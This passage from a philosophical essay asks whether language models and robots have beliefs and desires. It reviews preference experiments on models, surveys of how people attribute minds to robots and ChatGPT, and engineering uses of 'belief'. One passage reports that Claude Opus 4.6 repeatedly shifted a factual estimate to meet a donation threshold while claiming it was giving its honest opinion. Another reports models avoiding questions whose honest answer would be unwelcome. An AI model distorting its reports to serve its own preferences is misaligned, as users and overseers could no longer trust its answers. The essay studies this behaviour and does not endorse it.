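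Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject the hedonic theory because they can conceive of someone whose desire to do their duty moves them to act without any pleasure. A hedonist could reply that this person acts without wanting to. Everyday English allows this, since people say they don't want to go to the dentist even as they book the appointment. On Stalnaker's definition they do want to go, at least as a means to healthy teeth. So a robot that fetches pills only because someone told it to could want to fetch them in Stalnaker's sense and still lack something people often mean by "want".

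Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's best example of a machine with a desire is one of the agents in the simulated town of Smallville. Its initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Without reference to the party, an observer would have little to connect these conversations. The program uses the agent's goals to determine whether a new observation deserves attention, so the agent also meets the attention condition. Whether it would meet the hedonic condition depends on whether it can feel anything.

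In 2025, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman gave an interpretationist account of what ChatGPT wants. They hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these are part of the best theory of its behaviour, just as tectonic plates exist if they are part of the best theory of geology. The theory need not include structured representations inside the system. They also assign desires to the agent in a particular conversation, so ChatGPT can want different things in different conversations without being incoherent. To apply this account, we need to know which desires best explain a wide range of choices.

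### Which tasks models choose

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had twenty language models choose between tasks and then carry out the one they chose. In one experiment, the models chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues. The models usually chose the short version more often when the task was tedious, even when the researchers compared tasks that required the same amount of text. The difference was larger in more capable models.

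In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, but the researchers wrote twenty to elicit what models write when they can write about anything, which was mostly contemplative essays, often about memory or attention. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to every category of real question. The models also tended to avoid obscene questions and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

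The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories was typically more than 600 points on the Elo scale used in chess. At that gap, the model would choose the favourite about 97% of the time. More capable models were less likely to prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A.

The result for leisure questions is good evidence of a stable disposition, because it connects what models choose with what they write when nobody offers them a choice. A superficialist could accept the objection that the models simply choose questions whose answers come easily to them, since that would explain the disposition without showing that it isn't a desire.

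The models' choices also depended on things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, a 2026 paper by Buchanan and Foster, explains that a model with stable preferences should be equally likely to choose an option whatever its label. A model that is indifferent between two options should therefore choose "A" half the time. In Wang and colleagues' question experiment, six of the twenty models were so biased towards one position that they would choose it about three times in four when the options were equally attractive. The researchers corrected for this when they ranked the questions, but a model that chose by position would not have much of a preference about the options themselves.

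*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that a model ranks countries differently in different deployment contexts. If each conversation contains a different agent, as Goldstein and Lederman hold, this is no more puzzling than two people disagreeing. But a ranking from one context may be weak evidence of what the same model will want in another.

### Do the preferences motivate anything?

Many studies ask a model only to say which of two outcomes it prefers. In a typical question, which *Incoherent Values?* (2026) reproduces, the model reads about two states of the world and has to answer "A" or "B". Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) used many such comparisons to give each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model prefers it. The outcomes included a 10% fall in global poverty and the gift of a horse. In the standard version of this method, the probability that a model chooses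 outcome x over outcome y is

Pr(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)].

Here μ is an outcome's utility, σ measures how much its appeal varies from one question to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x's utility is one point higher than y's and both values of σ are 1, the model chooses x about 76% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices fitted such utilities better. They also calculated exchange rates, such as how many American lives a model treats as equal to one Japanese life.

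If these numbers measure desires, a model should work harder for an outcome with a high utility. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities that correctly predicted 94% of choices they had held back. They then asked the models to enter a competition by writing essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In some cases the model had ranked this outcome high, and in others low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

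| What differed between the two entries | How often judges preferred the entry named |
|---|---|
| High-ranked rather than low-ranked outcome | 51.2% for the high-ranked outcome |
| Plea for effort rather than no plea | 76.8% for the plea |
| "World-class" rather than "skilled" writer | 61.2% for "world-class" |
| Harmful outcome rather than no outcome | 40.5% for the harmful outcome |

The models could write better when the prompt called for it, but the prospect of an outcome they preferred made no detectable difference. Even the prospect of saving a thousand lives didn't improve their work compared with a competition with nothing at stake. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the utilities don't measure desires of the kind that motivate animals.

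That is a serious problem for anyone who infers desires from rankings alone. But the result for harmful outcomes supports attributing desires, because we should expect an agent that doesn't want a harm to write worse when success would fund it. Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers had probably trained models to avoid, which explains where the aversion came from but doesn't show that it isn't an aversion. Equally good work doesn't rule out a preference either, since a conscientious translator may work as well for a charity she merely likes as for one she loves.

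*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models try harder for outcomes they favour. The researchers told models to send money to a recipient using a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. Every model tried harder for some recipients than for others. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were most persistent when they could choose the recipient. In that condition, Gemini was still trying in 68% of its runs when the researchers stopped it after 300 turns.

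The experiment was exploratory, and a model might give up sooner because it is uneasy about a recipient, not because it cares less. Still, persistence after failure is central to what we expect of someone who wants something, and the quality of a single piece of writing may not reveal it.

Betley and colleagues also asked models to choose at random between two outings in Los Angeles for a group of friends. Their choices tended to match how much they had separately said they liked each activity. The correlation was about 0.8 for GPT-5.5 and 0.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it disappeared when the models could use a tool that flipped a coin. Claude Opus 4.8's choices matched its ratings of what would be good for the user more closely than its ratings of what it liked. An interpretationist could still explain those choices by a desire for the friends to have a good day.

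### Choices at a cost

A person who really wants something will usually give up something else to get it. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) tested whether three Claude models would do the same. Each model explored four virtual rooms of letters. One room held letters on subjects the model had said it liked, such as consciousness. The others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and hostile criticism of the model. After a model had read four letters, the researchers introduced coins. In some sessions, the favourite room cost 20 coins to enter and the hostile room only 2. In others, entering the favourite room earned 2 coins and entering the hostile room earned 20.

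| Average letters read per session | Favourite room, when it cost most | Hostile room, when it cost least | Favourite room, when it paid least | Hostile room, when it paid most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 5.8 |

Opus 4 mostly kept to its stated interests, though rewards nearly closed the gap between these and the alternatives. Sonnet 4 preferred its favourite room when there were no coins, but read more of the hostile letters once they paid well. Sonnet 3.7 had shown almost no preference even when all the rooms were free, so it had little preference to give up.

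The coins make these results hard to interpret. Nobody told the models what the coins were for, so they had no obvious reason to save them or earn more. Opus 4 sometimes acted as though it had run out of coins when it had plenty left. A model that pays 20 coins may therefore care a great deal about philosophy, care nothing about coins, or have a false belief about its balance. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers would have to offer something that the model demonstrably valued.

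In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave models a psychological questionnaire about topics such as autonomy and purpose in life. The answers generally changed when the researchers made an irrelevant change, such as asking for a flower emoji after every word. This is another reason to give more weight to what models do than to what they say about themselves.

But even real choices may not carry over from one kind of task to another. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave three models fifteen choice tests, ten established and five new, and compared the answers with the models' behaviour in three games about sharing and conserving resources. The models gave a partner's money about as much weight as their own in the tests, but almost no weight in the games. This held even in the last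 round, when there was no future cooperation to protect and the researchers had told the models how the partner would play.

Abels and colleagues found that preferences inferred from one game did help to predict behaviour in the others. The models were therefore consistent across games, but not beyond them. This may be because a game suggests a goal, to finish with a lot of points, which a simple question about dividing money does not. The models also changed their priorities, at least broadly, when the researchers told them to care about other things, such as equality or the environment.

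### Motives of one's own

That flexibility matters for Posłajko's proposal that a believer must have motives and plans of its own. The nursing robot's goal came from the hospital, and the Smallville agent's from its designers. On a dispositional theory, an assigned goal can still be a desire. But if the robot drops the goal as soon as the staff cancel the instruction, the motive is hardly its own.

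Goals that come from training are harder to classify because they persist when the user's instructions change, much as a person keeps tastes picked up in childhood. Wang and colleagues argue that developers didn't intend to train some of the preferences in their study, such as an aversion to tedious work, since companies want models to do that work. But the researchers had no access to the models before the later stages of training, so they couldn't tell where the aversion came from. It may come from human writing, which is full of complaints about dull work. A superficialist should care less about the aversion's origin than about whether it survives when the model adopts another persona or the user asks it to be patient.

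Opus 4's behaviour in the rooms is some evidence that a model can weigh competing aims, as something with independent motives would. Betley and colleagues found better evidence that a model's values can override its instructions. They asked models to estimate accurately how many spots all living giraffes have in total, and mentioned that money would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. In one run, the donation required an estimate below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised the figure several times until it reached 36 million, while insisting that it was giving its honest opinion.

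The giraffe experiment also complicates the study of belief, because if a model's values can change its estimates, the probabilities it reports may partly reflect what it wants. Yamin and colleagues checked for this in their medical cases by telling models about different costs before asking for probabilities, and the costs they inferred hardly changed. Researchers would need to repeat that check wherever a model might favour one answer.

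There is much less evidence of unprompted motives. Wang and colleagues gave models "free time" with web search and a computer. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Weaker models often got confused and stopped early. These choices are revealing, but each session began with an invitation and lasted at most ten turns.

An agent that can spend a day on a software project is a much more capable planner than Posłajko's mix of a chatbot and a Roomba. It has to divide the job into parts, notice when an approach fails and find another. The forum post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* describes this kind of success and wanting things, in a behaviourist sense, as "two sides of the same coin". A chess program that can win however its opponent moves is reliably steering the board towards checkmate, and an agent that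 finishes a long project despite unexpected obstacles is likewise steering towards a goal.

This is a good argument that such agents have desires in Stalnaker's sense, at least while they work. It doesn't show that the desires are independent, because the user may have chosen the goal and the agent only the means. We could learn more by cancelling the project halfway through. A human contractor would turn to other things she wanted to do. If the agent waited for its next instruction, it would still resemble the chatbot-Roomba in the respect that matters to Posłajko, however sophisticated its planning had been.

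### Why the evidence for desire is weaker

There is currently less evidence that language models have lasting desires of their own than that they have stable beliefs. Smolin and Wilder could predict strong models' decisions from a single degree of belief across different subjects and ways of framing the choice. Preferences expressed in one setting have been less reliable predictors of behavior in another. Models' rankings of outcomes didn't predict their effort in Zhou and Ackerman's competitions, and their choices about dividing money didn't predict how they would play Abels and colleagues' games.

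Desires are also harder to test than beliefs. Researchers can put a fact in a prompt and check whether a model uses it, or compare the model's answers with what is true, but there is no correct answer to whether a model should prefer philosophy to coding. Models mostly do what users ask, and a system that follows instructions well gives little sign of what it would do without them. Goldstein and Levinstein reach a similar view on different grounds, regarding the evidence that language models represent the world as strong, but the models' behaviour in games as only suggestive of the plans and goals that a psychology of belief and desire requires.

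On Stalnaker's account, a system can't have beliefs without desires, but the tests of belief\* need only modest desires, which the prompt can supply. When Smolin and Wilder told a model to screen patients above a certain risk, they could interpret its decisions only by supposing that it was trying to follow that instruction. Similarly, if the nursing robot keeps looking for the pills after finding the drawer empty, a nurse has good reason to say that it wants to find them, in a sense that doesn't imply feeling, though she would need much more evidence to say that it wants to be a nurse.

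## Experiments on how people describe robots

Schwitzgebel expects people who work with a nursing robot to say that it thinks the pills are in the drawer, whether or not they believe it feels anything, and eventually to mean this literally. Because this is a prediction about what people will say and mean, no test of a robot could confirm it.

Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022) reviewed 155 experiments on how people describe robots in *Mental State Attribution to Robots*. They found that people attribute mental states more readily to robots than to computers, and most readily to other people. This ordering seems to depend partly on whether the machine interacts socially. Attribution also varies with the person's age and motivation, and with the robot's appearance and behaviour. Studies that ask people for their opinions sometimes conflict with studies that record their reactions or brain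 activity, so the findings can depend heavily on the method.

### Ratings and forced choices

The simplest method is to show people a robot and ask them to rate its ability to plan, remember or feel pain. Researchers have no standard questionnaire for this. Galvez and Hanono (2024) searched 501 papers for valid and reliable ways to measure what people think about the minds of humanoid robots, and kept only 11. Even the questionnaires in those papers seldom measured mental-state attribution on its own. Ratings also reveal little about the words people would choose for themselves. Someone who gives a robot 60 out of 100 for "knowing" might never use the word for a robot outside the study.

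Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, showed 106 Italian speakers 34 picture stories about a humanoid robot called iCub. Each story had three photographs and a slider with a sentence at either end. One sentence gave a mechanical explanation of what iCub did, such as calibration or a malfunction, and the other gave a mental explanation, such as curiosity or desire. Participants moved the slider towards the sentence they found more plausible.

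The average rating was 40.73 on a scale from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental). But the averages for individual stories ranged from 10.07 to 78.16, and participants tended to move the slider towards one end or the other. Of the 89 people who were unfamiliar with robots, 62 leaned towards mechanical explanations overall and 27 towards mental ones.

Marchesi and colleagues report no difference between scenes where iCub was alone and scenes where it had company. However, they did not test whether one kind of scene scored higher, only whether people who gave high ratings to one scene of a given kind also gave high ratings to the others. The scores they list average about 54 for the eleven scenes with one person and about 35 for the twenty-one with no one. The two scenes with two people average only 29, and the scenes differ in other ways, so company may not be the cause. Still,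 the pattern fits the review's finding about social interaction.

The study's main statistical test is weak. It showed that the average rating was reliably above zero, the mechanical end of the slider, but people would have produced that result just by not moving the slider all the way to that end every time. The study also had no comparison with a human. The researchers tried one, but participants found it very strange to explain a person's movements in mechanical terms.

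Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) developed this task further in *The Intentional Stance Test-2* to measure how much individuals differ. But a forced choice cannot show what people would have said unprompted. Someone who finds "surprise" a more plausible explanation than "calibration" might otherwise have said only that the robot turned its head.

### Explanations and predictions

Researchers can avoid suggesting an answer by asking people why a robot did something and then classifying their replies. De Graaf and Malle (2019) did this in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, building on Malle's earlier work on how people explain one another's behaviour.

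Suppose a robot turns back halfway down a corridor. The explanation "its wheel slipped" gives only a cause. "It thought the corridor was blocked" gives the robot's reason as a belief, and "it wanted to get to the lift" gives it as a desire. "Because the corridor was blocked" contains no mental word, but it can also give the robot's reason, since the speaker may be assuming that the robot noticed the obstacle and acted on it.

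Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, cite this study as part of the evidence that people spontaneously explain robots' behaviour with the same tools they use for human behaviour. Spontaneous explanations support Schwitzgebel better than slider ratings do, because participants were not given the mental words. But explanations that contain no mental word are hard to classify. "The lift stopped because the door was blocked" has the same form as these explanations, and few people who say it think the lift noticed anything.

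Marchesi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that compared robots with people directly. Participants read about a person or a humanoid robot doing something well or badly, such as making a fantastic cake or burning it. They then rated how intentional the behaviour was and how plausible various explanations were. The ratings for people and robots were very similar, but participants were less confident about the robot. They may have felt they were stretching the meaning of the words, or they may just have known less about robots.

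Schwitzgebel thinks belief talk will spread because it helps people predict what robots will do, but neither ratings nor explanations test whether it helps. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, made the same criticism of the research in general and recommended the false-belief task from developmental psychology, with a robot in place of the doll. To predict what a mistaken robot will do, an observer has to consider what it has and hasn't registered.

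Thellman and Ziemke say that if a participant makes the wrong prediction, we can attribute this directly to a failure to ascribe the false belief. With robots, there are other possible explanations. The participant may not know what the robot can perceive, since a robot facing away from the drawer may still see it through another camera. Or the participant may ascribe the false belief but not expect the robot to act sensibly.

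Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, argues that attributing beliefs and desires to a robot is independent of expecting it to act rationally on them, and that the usual questionnaires measure only the attribution. A pedestrian might think that a driverless car wants to avoid hurting anyone, yet still step back from the crossing because it could act irrationally. Knowing what the car wants would then be little help in predicting what it will do. Schwitzgebel's prediction therefore depends on people both attributing beliefs to robots and relying on the robots to act accordingly.

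Thellman and de Graaf used a scene from a false-belief task to find out whether people think robots have beliefs about other minds. In an online experiment, 155 participants watched a video of someone trying to trick a humanoid robot called Pepper by distracting it and moving a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one. When explaining what Pepper did, 19% of them attributed to it a belief that the person was deceiving it.

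These participants were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot when negotiating over how to share resources. They may have been warier because they thought Pepper understood deception, though people who are suspicious in general might give both responses. A substantial minority therefore attributed much more to the robot than the simple beliefs about pills and drawers in Schwitzgebel's example. Thellman and de Graaf worry that such people expect more of robots than robots can do, since robots arguably have no working understanding of other minds.

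### Knowing without feeling

Surveys suggest that people separate belief from feeling when they describe robots, at least in the case of knowledge. If they credited robots with beliefs only when they also credited them with feelings, talk of robot beliefs could hardly spread in the way Schwitzgebel expects.

Thellman and Ziemke summarise earlier studies, whose findings differ on which experiences people deny to robots. In 2007, Gray, Gray and Wegner found that people tended to credit robots with memory, planning and thought, but not with fear, pain or pleasure. In Sytsma and Machery's 2010 study, participants were unwilling to attribute states that feel good or bad, such as pain and anger, but more willing to attribute neutral ones, such as seeing red. Buckwalter and Phelan (2013) found that the answers also depended on what the robot was for.

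Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, found that people rated ChatGPT as far more capable of mental states related to intelligence than of those related to experience. In the summer of 2024, 410 adults in the United States rated its capacity for twenty mental states on a scale from 1 to 100. The average rating was 59.39 for the ten states related to intelligence, which included knowing, reasoning and planning. It was 12.25 for the ten related to experience, which included fear, happiness and guilt.

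The participants also judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change each answer after seeing advice they thought came from ChatGPT. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier. Participants who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent were much more likely to follow the advice, while those who credited it with more experience were slightly less likely to. People apparently distinguish intelligence from experience when deciding whether to rely on a machine, as well as when filling in a questionnaire.

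This is encouraging for Schwitzgebel, but "believing" wasn't one of the twenty states. People may be more willing to say that ChatGPT knows something than that it believes it, since "I believe" often signals faith or doubt in everyday English. They may also be comfortable with "knows" because they already use it for simpler technology, as in "my phone knows where I am."

The same participants rated how likely ChatGPT was to have conscious experiences, and 57% chose something above the minimum. *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024) reported an earlier survey in which about two thirds did so. In the later study, a rating of 2 out of 100 was enough to count towards the majority, and half of all participants chose 6 or less. Most people seem unwilling to rule out consciousness entirely, but the Live Science headline *Most ChatGPT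 users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* makes this sound like a firm conviction.

The features that make a chatbot seem conscious also differ from those that make it seem knowledgeable. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) describes a survey in which a chatbot's apparent knowledge had less effect on how conscious it seemed than its reflections on its own thinking and its expressions of emotion. The same feature made a chatbot seem more conscious to some people and less conscious to others. If people judge knowledge and consciousness by different cues, a machine could come to seem very knowledgeable without seeming any more conscious.

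### Whether people mean it

Someone can say that a robot knows where the pills are without meaning it literally. Thellman and Ziemke therefore ask separately which mental states people ascribe to robots and whether people think robots really have them. They give the example of Donald Duck chasing two chipmunks who are stealing his popcorn. We readily explain the chase by his anger, although we know that a cartoon character has no mental states.

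Datteri makes the same distinction when explaining Dennett's intentional stance. When a robot vacuum cleaner with a low battery turns towards the kitchen, an observer can treat it as if it wants to recharge and believes its docking station is there, without thinking that it really wants anything.

A nurse who says that the robot thinks the pills are in the drawer may mean it literally. But she may also be using the sentence as shorthand for something about the robot's software, or playing along as people do with a child's toy, or she may find the sentence useful without having any opinion about the robot's mind. An experiment on whether people will come to mean such sentences literally has to distinguish these cases.

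Asking people directly doesn't work well, because they may take a question about what a robot knows as a question about whether robots have minds. Thellman and Ziemke cite a 2008 study by Fussell and colleagues to show that someone may describe a robot's behaviour in mental terms and then deny that it has a mind. The person may only be repeating the platitude that robots don't have minds, not giving their real opinion. Measuring people's reactions avoids this problem, but some reactions are reflexes, which are poor evidence of what people mean by a word. Datteri, for example, mentions research suggesting that people follow a robot's gaze by reflex when they adopt the intentional stance towards it.

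A more informative design gives people another way to describe the same behaviour. In a 2014 study by Fiala and colleagues, participants could say, for example, that a robot "identified the location of the box" or that it "knew the location of the box". They preferred the descriptions without mental states, which suggests that people may say "knew" mainly when they can't think of a better description. This is probably the most awkward result for Schwitzgebel, because he expects people to adopt sentences about what robots know.

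However, the researchers supplied the alternative, while a busy nurse would have to think of one herself. "Identified" also doesn't work when the robot is wrong. If someone has moved the pills, the robot hasn't identified their location, but we can still say that it thinks they are in the drawer. An equally short description without mental words is hard to find, so a version of this experiment about a robot's mistakes might produce different results.

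Researchers could test for literal use more directly by combining these methods. Participants would describe a robot's mistake in their own words, read a mechanical description that predicted the robot's behaviour equally well, and then say whether their own description was literally true. They would do the same for a human colleague and for a cartoon character such as Donald Duck. If they defended "it thinks the pills are in the drawer" as firmly for the robot as for the colleague, that would be good evidence that they meant it literally. If they withdrew it as readily as they would for Donald Duck, they were probably speaking figuratively.

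### One behaviour, three explanations

A robot's own words may also affect how people describe it. *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots* (Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform built to study this. The platform simulates a wheeled, non-humanoid robot that the user can send around a bookshop or a small house. A language model answers the user's questions for the robot in one of three styles.

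When the user sends the robot to the wellness bookshelf, the robot in the mentalistic version says "I believe I know where I'm going". In the goal-based version it explains the purpose of the movement, and in the mechanical version it reports a velocity command. Researchers could show different people the same video with one of these conversations or with none, and compare how readily they attribute beliefs to the robot. Any difference would be due to the words, because the movements would be identical.

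Pisaneschi and colleagues present a design for the platform with sample conversations but no data from participants, so their work doesn't yet show whether people accept a robot's description of itself.

The samples also have problems that would need fixing before an experiment. The mentalistic robot says which bookshelf it is going to, while the mechanical one mostly gives numbers, so people might respond to how easy the robot is to understand rather than to its mental vocabulary. The styles also overlap, since the mechanical robot says at one point that its "goal" is to arrive at its target. And the mentalistic robot describes a bed as "the cozy spot where I can rest and recharge", which suggests comfort as well as belief. A test of Schwitzgebel's prediction would need a robot that talked about its beliefs without hinting at feelings.

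Even cautious talk about one's own beliefs can suggest experience. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) reports that people attribute more experience to language models that use phrases such as "I might be wrong". The simulated robot uses similar language when it says it isn't entirely sure of its position. If talking robots routinely express such doubt, their users may find it harder to separate belief from feeling than the ChatGPT ratings suggest.

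### What short experiments can't measure

Participants in Marchesi and colleagues' study saw photographs of a robot, and those in Thellman and de Graaf's study watched a video. The participants who rated ChatGPT may have used it before, but it has no body and doesn't fetch things. None of these participants had depended on a robot at work for months, as the nurses in Schwitzgebel's example would. People who depend on a robot that way might use mental words more often because they need them, or less often because they learn how the robot goes wrong.

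Indirect evidence about familiarity is mixed. According to Live Science, people who used tools like ChatGPT more often were more likely to attribute some consciousness to them. Using the tools may have caused this, or people inclined to see minds in machines may enjoy using them more. In Marchesi and colleagues' study, the 17 participants who had some familiarity with robots gave slightly more mechanical answers than the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

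Many of the questions were also leading. Asking participants to rate how much guilt ChatGPT can feel introduces an idea that might never have occurred to them, and a slider between two explanations suggests that one is roughly right. Letting participants explain in their own words avoids this, but researchers still have to decide which replies count as attributing a mental state. The participants came from only a few countries, and words for belief differ between languages.

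Schwitzgebel predicts that the use of words will shift over years, and the biggest gap in the evidence is about change over time. The two surveys about ChatGPT come closest to measuring this. The proportion of people who gave it the lowest possible rating for consciousness rose from 33% to 43% in thirteen months. But the surveys had different participants, and the later one added the task about countries, so the rise may not reflect a change of opinion. Even a real rise would fit Schwitzgebel's prediction, since he expects people to keep arguing about whether machines are conscious while agreeing about what the machines believe.

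When the University of Waterloo announced the earlier survey, it left to future research the question of how the same people's attributions change over time. To test Schwitzgebel's prediction, researchers would need to ask the same hospital staff every year what the robot thinks and whether it feels anything. The prediction would gain support if staff became steadily more willing to say that the robot literally thinks the pills are in the drawer, while still denying that it has feelings.

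## Belief words in engineering, research and the press

Engineers, researchers and journalists leave dated records of how they describe machines. These records can show a word changing its meaning over decades, which hour-long experiments can't. Robotics engineers have written about robots' "beliefs" since the 1990s. If they mean this literally, the change that Schwitzgebel predicts may already have begun.

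### A robot's belief about where it is

A robot that has a map of a building still has to work out where on the map it is, using imperfect sensors and wheels that slip. *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 2011) describes a method that two robots used while guiding museum visitors in Bonn and Washington. The program assigns a probability to every position the robot might be in, and engineers call this set of probabilities the robot's belief. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, still defines a "belief distribution" this way.

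Suppose someone switches on a nursing robot in either the ward or the storeroom. The robot has no information about which, so it starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. Its camera then reports a bed. In the ward the camera reports a bed 90% of the time. In the storeroom it does so 30% of the time, because it sometimes mistakes shelves for a bed. Bayes' rule multiplies each room's old probability by the probability of getting that report there, then divides by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

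Bel(ward) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

The storeroom gets the remaining 0.25. Suppose the robot now tries to drive through the door into the other room, but one time in ten its wheels slip and it stays where it was. The probability that it is in the storeroom becomes 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. Its best guess is slightly less certain than before, because moving adds a source of error.

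A belief of this kind can be badly wrong. In what engineers call the kidnapped robot problem, someone carries the robot to another place without giving it any data about the move. The robot at first assigns a high probability to the wrong position, but a good program lets it recover when its sensor readings don't match that position.

Whether "belief" here has its ordinary sense is less clear. One way to test whether a word has two senses is to apply it to two things at once. "My grandmother and my laptop both have a good memory" sounds like a joke, because "memory" has acquired a separate sense for computers. The engineers' "belief" is similar. They can ask whether a robot's belief has two peaks, or whether it divides the floor into squares of 10 or 40 centimetres, but nobody would ask either question about a nurse's belief that she is in the ward. They could also write "probability distribution"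 throughout and lose nothing. But the two senses are related, since statisticians and economists spoke of people's degrees of belief before engineers spoke of robots'. Fox and colleagues slip into everyday language when they describe a robot as "quite certain about its position".

The engineers' term also refers to something inside the machine. If a fault stopped the stored probabilities from affecting anything the robot did, the robot would still have a belief in the engineers' sense, but no belief\* about where it was. Another robot could find its way equally well by a different method and have the belief\* without the probabilities. Engineering usage is therefore closer to representationalism than to superficialism, so its spread would be poor evidence for Schwitzgebel's forecast.

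Belief-desire-intention software is closer to everyday talk. Researchers developed it in the 1980s and 1990s, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how plans guide people's actions. Such a program stores beliefs (usually statements it treats as true), desires (outcomes it could pursue) and intentions (the plans it is carrying out). A nursing robot might have the belief that the pills are in the second drawer, the desire to deliver them by eight, and the intention to drive to the drawer. It repeatedly updates its beliefs from its sensors, carries out the next step of its plan, and drops the plan if it becomes impossible.

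The designers deliberately copied the way people explain one another's actions, so the shared word is not a coincidence. But the label is little evidence that the robot has beliefs, because renaming the list of beliefs "list 1" would not change how the robot behaves. Critics call such hopeful labels "wishful mnemonics", a phrase used in Tech Policy Press' *We need to talk about how we talk about AI*. For a superficialist, what the robot believes\* about the pills depends on what it does with the list, whatever programmers call the list.

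### Counting human-like language

Outside these technical uses, researchers have tried to measure how often writers describe AI as they would a person. In *AnthroScore*, Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) hide the name of the technology in a sentence and have a language model estimate how likely human and non-human pronouns are to fill the gap. A sentence in which a system "must decide" whether to accept a job suits "he" or "she" better than most sentences about software do. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability of a human pronoun divided by that of a non-human one. It is 0 if they are equally likely, and about 1.1 if a human pronoun is three times as likely. The average in one random sample was −3.28, so a non-human pronoun was about 27 times as likely.

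The study scored 601,964 abstracts of computer science and statistics papers from May 2007 to September 2023, and 55,185 abstracts from computational linguistics. Scores tended to rise over the years in both sets, and papers about language models scored higher than other papers. The 13,719 news headlines and opening lines that cited the research scored higher still, but their scores showed no reliable rise over time.

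Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, adapted the measure to count abstracts with at least one sentence in which a human pronoun was the more likely fit. Among 158,847 computer science papers, the proportion rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers that mentioned language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. Some of the increase could reflect longer abstracts, which have more chances to include such a sentence.

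These figures measure human-like language in general, and perhaps very little of it concerns belief. The verbs Cheng and colleagues found most typical of high-scoring sentences include "learn", "fool" and "decide", but not "believe", "think" or "know".

In *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025) had people label the claims in abstracts from a 2022 computational linguistics conference and in 49 news articles from May and June 2023.

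| Wording of the claim | Research abstracts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Not human-like | 77.3% | 75.5% |
| Ambiguous, such as "the model learnt" | 19.8% | 17.2% |
| Explicit, such as "the model knows" | 2.9% | 7.3% |

Most of the human-like wording was therefore the kind that specialists read as technical terms. The readers' labels also correlated only weakly with AnthroScore (0.19). Shardlow and colleagues trained a program on the labels, and it did better on abstracts it hadn't seen (0.52). They then applied it to 44,870 abstracts from 1990 to 2023. By this measure too, human-like wording rose at every conference they examined. Two quite different methods thus suggest that such wording has increased in research writing, though neither shows an increase in talk of belief.

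A study at Iowa State University examined how often news writers used mental verbs, such as "learns" and "understands", with "AI" and "ChatGPT". Mackiewicz, one of the researchers, told News From The States that these pairings were less common than earlier research and opinion pieces had suggested. Some of them only appeared to treat AI as human. "AI needs more electricity", for instance, implies no more about a mind than "the car needs petrol".

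Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) report similar restraint in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*. They collected 18,032 articles published by 15 English-language outlets between 2022 and 2024, and found 1,631 that were mainly about language models. Of these, 45.5% presented the technology as doing things, but only 8.8% described it in explicitly mental terms. They found none that described it as having feelings or experiences.

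The absence of feelings fits Schwitzgebel's forecast that people will talk about what machines think without implying that they feel anything. But 8.8% is a small share, and some of those articles used mental language to criticise chatbots, for example by calling them "bullshitters".

All these writers were describing software for readers, whereas the nurses in Schwitzgebel's example talk to colleagues about a machine in the same room. Manufacturers' manuals, owners' reviews of robot vacuum cleaners, and handover notes from hospitals that use delivery robots would be closer to his example. Comparing them would also show whether people who make robots describe them differently from people who work near them.

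### Objections to the word

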